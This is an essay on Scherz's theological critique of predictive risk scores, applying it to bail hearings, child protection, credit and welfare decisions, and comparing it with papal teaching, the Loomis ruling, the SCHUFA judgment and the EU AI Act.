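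Suppose a nurse visits a man with diabetes every week because a model predicted large hospital bills. After six months, his blood sugar is under control and his predicted costs have dropped. A manager who judges the programme by its savings will then send the nurse to somebody else, which may be a sensible use of her time. The programme would look successful in a trial that counted hospital admissions, but the man may reasonably conclude that the visits were never for his benefit.

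An observer could notice what the trial missed, such as whether the nurse had time to listen or how staff talked about the man when he was out of the room. These observations are the most direct evidence available on whether a service treats someone as a person, but they are weak evidence about causes. Without a comparison, an ethnographer can't tell whether the data made the staff more distant or whether staff at a hospital short of money would have been just as distant with paper files. Some of the patients might otherwise have had no visits at all.

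The Colorado trial offers a partial check, because Grimon and Mills also analysed the notes that teams took during their meetings. When the score was available, workers were more likely to mention siblings, custody, and what was new in the family's situation. The improvement in children's health came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a long case history and let them give more attention to the current report. In these meetings, a score computed from other families' records seems to have made the discussion more specific to each family. The families took no part in the discussion, and those who received no visit often never learned that someone had reported them.

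## What Scherz recommends, and how church teaching and law compare

In the third part of *Tomorrow's Troubles*, Scherz considers how Christians can use risk tools. He keeps the tools but gives them a smaller role. He recommends that people who have to act together first settle what good they are seeking, then consult the probabilities as an "aid to deliberation" and make the decision themselves. He has in mind ordinary settings such as health clinics, zoning rules and waste-water management.

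He calls a society that works this way "Epimethean", after Epimetheus, whose name means "hindsight" and who in Greek myth is the brother of Prometheus, or "foresight". Such a society would rest on hope and trust and "encourage virtues that more broadly reduce risks" instead of trying to control each person's actions. In criminal justice, that might mean funding mentors and drug treatment before electronic tags, though Scherz does not give this example.

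### A bail hearing on Scherz's terms

Scherz does not set out a procedure for courts, so this example applies his view to a case he does not discuss. The man with a score of 40% is now asking for release before his trial. The law already names the goods at stake: he should come back for trial, nobody should get hurt in the meantime, and he should keep his liberty unless there is a strong reason to take it away.

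The judge begins with the allegation, the police evidence and the man's own account, and notes what she is inclined to do. After she has done this, the clerk shows the score to her, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer at the same time. It is a plain statement of the rearrest rate among similar defendants, not a grade.

The man can then reply that one of the arrests belongs to a cousin with the same name, or that the form leaves out his steady job. He may also accept the score and offer a plan, such as moving in with his brother and reporting to an officer twice a week. If the judge still detains him, she has to give a reason specific to him, such as a threat he made to a witness last week, and explain why the plan does not address it. Citing his 40% score would not be enough. If the score changed her decision, she records that too, so that an appeal court can see how much it mattered.

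The order matters because a judge who sees the score first may let it influence how she interprets everything else. But the score must be able to change her decision, or it serves no purpose. A rule that always favoured first impressions would have preserved the racial gap that the score seems to have narrowed in the Colorado child-protection trial.

Many bail hearings last a few minutes. A county that gave every defendant a half-hour hearing like this would need more judges and defence lawyers.

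Scherz's condition that people first agree on the good they seek is harder to meet. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer may accept the same goods and still disagree about how much danger is worth accepting for one man's liberty. Scherz told Camosy that politics now consists largely of controlling risks, with little agreement on which to put first. In practice, a legislature has to set the balance and the judge has to apply it. Trust can also be misplaced, and if the man hurts somebody after his release, the victim will have had no say at the hearing.

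### The price of a day in jail

Scherz also rejects cost-benefit analysis in his book. His suspicion of it is partly right, but he seems to go too far, because he does not discuss what role it might have under proper controls.

Suppose a county could jail 1,000 defendants for 60 days each, at $100 a day, and expects this to prevent 100 of them from being rearrested. The jail cost is $6 million. If an analyst values each prevented rearrest at $80,000, the benefit is $8 million, which exceeds the cost by $2 million. But the other 900 defendants would not have been rearrested anyway, and together they lose 54,000 days of freedom. If the analyst values each of those days at more than about $37, the plan's total cost exceeds its benefit. The result therefore depends on the value assigned to a day of freedom, which arrest data cannot determine.

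That is a good reason to debate publicly how to weigh freedom against safety, but a poor reason to stop calculating the tradeoff. A county that refused to calculate it would still be trading one against the other, and would know less about how much of each was involved.

Scherz told Camosy that risk analysis has helped solve problems of disease, famine and business failure, and that societies need to confront the risks of new diseases and natural disasters. A government can hardly choose between flood defences and vaccines without comparing what each costs and achieves. To be consistent, Scherz should treat cost-benefit analysis as he treats risk scores, as something to consult before deciding.

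### Doubts about every remedy

Two years after the book, Scherz was less confident about remedies in general. In *AI as Person, Paradigm, and Structure*, he surveyed how theologians had responded to AI. Many had given up the instrumentalist view that a tool is neutral and only its use is good or bad. Some critics asked whether AI has the qualities of a person, others studied its effects on character, and others examined its place in structures of sin, a Catholic term for social arrangements that grow out of wrongdoing and lead people into more of it. The constructive proposals relied on principles, communities or virtues, and Scherz concluded that none fully answers the critics.

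Applying the argument to recidivism scores, which again are not Scherz's own example, makes the conclusion plausible. Both sides in the dispute over COMPAS in Broward County could appeal to the principle of fairness. A community panel can reject a tool but cannot undo the years of uneven policing behind its data. Even a judge who reads a score prudently learns only about the people police chose to arrest. Patrols, records and scores can together produce injustice that no official intends.

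Scherz's conclusion also counts against his own book, because prudence is a virtue and deliberation needs a community. If the injustice lies in the system a judge works in, changing her habits would not be enough.

### The research group's safeguards

The AI Research Group's recommendations deal more directly with institutions. In the final chapter of *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, Gaudet and colleagues call for legislation, which they think protects rights better than voluntary agreements do. They also want any government body that plans to use AI in welfare or the courts to answer four questions first:

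- Was the training data unbiased?
- Did it come from people similar to those the program will assess?
- Has the agency asked the affected community for its opinion?
- How will the program interact with the rest of the welfare or justice system?

After the launch, administrators should watch for unintended effects. If bias appears, they should halt the program until they have dealt with the source. The group would rule out programs that leave too many openings for bias, such as facial recognition.

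Taken literally, the first question would rule out almost every recidivism tool, since arrest records always reflect where police patrol. Halting a biased program helps only if the officials who replace it are fairer. An agency would do better to compare the decisions its staff make with and without the score.

The group's demand for an easy appeal to a human being is stronger. The group reasons that a person can adjust a general rule or prediction to the situation at hand, which is close to Scherz's idea of prudence. The chapter describes someone who loses benefits because a fraud-detection program made a mistake, and then faces a two-month wait and endless telephone menus. Such a person may give up. The group therefore asks agencies to employ enough staff to hear appeals and to give those staff the power to correct mistakes.

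In bail cases, even a quick appeal may come too late. A man who spends a week in jail before a second judge releases him may already have lost his job, so defendants must have a chance to respond to their risk scores before the judge decides on bail.

### Mercy and delegated decisions

In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching, Pope Leo XIV warns that institutions may fully delegate decisions about jobs, credit, public services and reputation to automated systems (section 102). Quoting an earlier text, he writes that such systems do not know compassion, mercy, forgiveness or "the hope that people are able to change". In section 103 he adds that an exclusion that looks neutral is hard to object to, and that political responsibility disappears when nobody answers for the judgment.

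Leo and Scherz both object to letting a system decide and want a person to remain responsible. Leo's appeal to mercy goes further than an appeal to accuracy. Suppose a woman stopped paying her debts during a divorce six years ago and now asks for a loan. Better data might show that she is a good risk, in which case a lender needs no mercy to approve her. Mercy would mean giving her another chance even if the forecast remains poor.

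Replacing the program with a bank clerk would not be enough, because a clerk who must follow a fixed rule cannot show a borrower mercy either. Legislators can also provide a rough kind of forgiveness by limiting the data that lenders see. US law, for example, makes credit bureaus drop most missed payments from their reports after seven years. Borrowers get this relief after the same period whether or not they have changed, but it does not depend on a clerk's sympathy.

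Leo also argues that AI is not morally neutral, because its designers choose what it measures and what it ignores. If a system excludes people and gives them no way to appeal, he writes, its criteria already contradict human dignity. He wants it to be clear at every stage, from design to use, who must justify a decision and repair any harm.

Scherz and Pope Leo draw on the same tradition, and both quote Romano Guardini, so these similarities are not evidence that Scherz influenced the pope. In a January 2026 interview for ThinkND's *Catholicism's Humanist Perspective on AI*, Scherz said that *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, cites the group's book. Leo's encyclical cites *Antiqua et Nova* several times, but these citations don't show that Scherz's own argument on risk influenced it.

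### What the law requires

The *Loomis* ruling is the closest American law comes to Scherz's formula. In it, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a COMPAS score may not be the determinative factor in a sentence. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. A pre-sentence report that contains a score must also carry written warnings, including that the score rests on group data and that the company keeps its method secret.

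The weakness is that a judge can find independent reasons after the score has influenced her, and her written decision would look the same either way. This is why she notes a provisional view first in the hearing described above. Loomis could also dispute the facts that went into the score but not the calculation, because the method is secret.

European law pays more attention to how much a score influences a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a customer a loan. The agency argued that the bank had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. EU data protection law generally forbids such decisions when they seriously affect someone, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation.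 Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result.

Under this test, a human signature does not prove that a human made the decision. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a fixed score draws strongly on that score, even if an employee sends the letter. The judge in the Dane County bail trial often departed from the recommendations, so probably did not draw strongly on them. The ruling is a better fit than *Loomis* for Scherz's worry about officials who defer to a program, because it depends on what the lender does with the score.

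The EU's AI Act goes further and, since 2 February 2025, has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Its preamble invokes the presumption of innocence and says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, a view close to Antony Duff's and Scherz's. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity.

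Because of the word "solely", a tool like COMPAS, which uses a convicted person's record and leaves the decision to a judge, could fall outside the ban. The Act also lists high-risk uses that it permits under conditions, including some police tools for predicting reoffending, systems that assess creditworthiness, and systems that decide who gets public benefits. Developers of these systems must check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible, and the people affected can ask for an explanation of the decision. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for credit and benefits.

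Scherz puts first a discussion of the good that the decision should serve, and none of these rules requires one. A lender can explain its score, check its data and offer a human review while aiming only for profit.

### Present institutions or catastrophe

Scherz's concern with courts, clinics and workplaces reflects his view that the main danger lies in how people use AI. Christian reported that he told the US bishops the future will probably be neither a paradise nor human extinction. In the ThinkND interview, Scherz said he feared that people would overestimate AI and use it in ways that disrupt society or push out what humans bring to medicine and work. He said he did not fear a superintelligent system that kills everyone.

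His first reason was that machines have no consciousness and are "statistically determined". This does little to rule out a catastrophe, because a program does not need to be conscious to cause one. Scherz partly conceded this when he said that a glitch in an AI running the power grid could bring the grid down. His second reason was that new technologies change society slowly. He cited *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and how long businesses took to learn to use electricity. If AI follows that pattern, governments have years to work out how to regulate it.

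Others close to Scherz are more worried. His research group wrote in 2024 that AI does present an existential threat. Christian (2026) reported in *Experts* that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the development of automated AI research. Brian Patrick Green, who co-edited the group's second book with Scherz, said the people closest to the technology know best what it can do and that others should respect their judgment.

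Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) argues for the opposite priority, faulting Leo's encyclical for concentrating on familiar problems such as algorithmic bias and water use and leaving out artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risk. The same complaint would apply to much of Scherz's work. But a county can reform its bail hearings without hindering research on catastrophic risk, and its reasons for doing so hold whichever forecast about AI is right.

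### When the system can read the whole file

Scherz told the bishops that AI is "just statistics", a phrase he got from a researcher. Leo similarly describes machine learning as "statistical adaptation". Whether "just statistics" describes the newest systems is disputed, but Scherz's case against risk scores does not depend on the answer, because COMPAS is a statistical formula.

The phrase matters more for a language model that reads the whole case file and writes out its reasons. The AI Research Group (2025), in *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, covers both older expert systems and generative AI, but the two raise different problems here. A model that reads the file can take into account the brother's offer, or the fact that the man left his job to nurse his mother, even if no earlier defendant had a similar history. The complaint that a score ignores whatever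 the form leaves out is then much weaker.

Scherz could reply that the model still does not understand what it reads. The more useful questions for a court are whether the model's recommendation gets the relevant facts right and whether the defence can challenge it. Even a very good recommendation would not settle how to weigh the defendant's liberty against the danger he might pose, or replace his hearing.

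Written reasons bring a new difficulty, because they may be persuasive without being what produced the model's recommendation. Judges can rationalise too, but a court can run the model again on the same file without the brother's offer and see whether the recommendation changes, which it cannot do with a judge.
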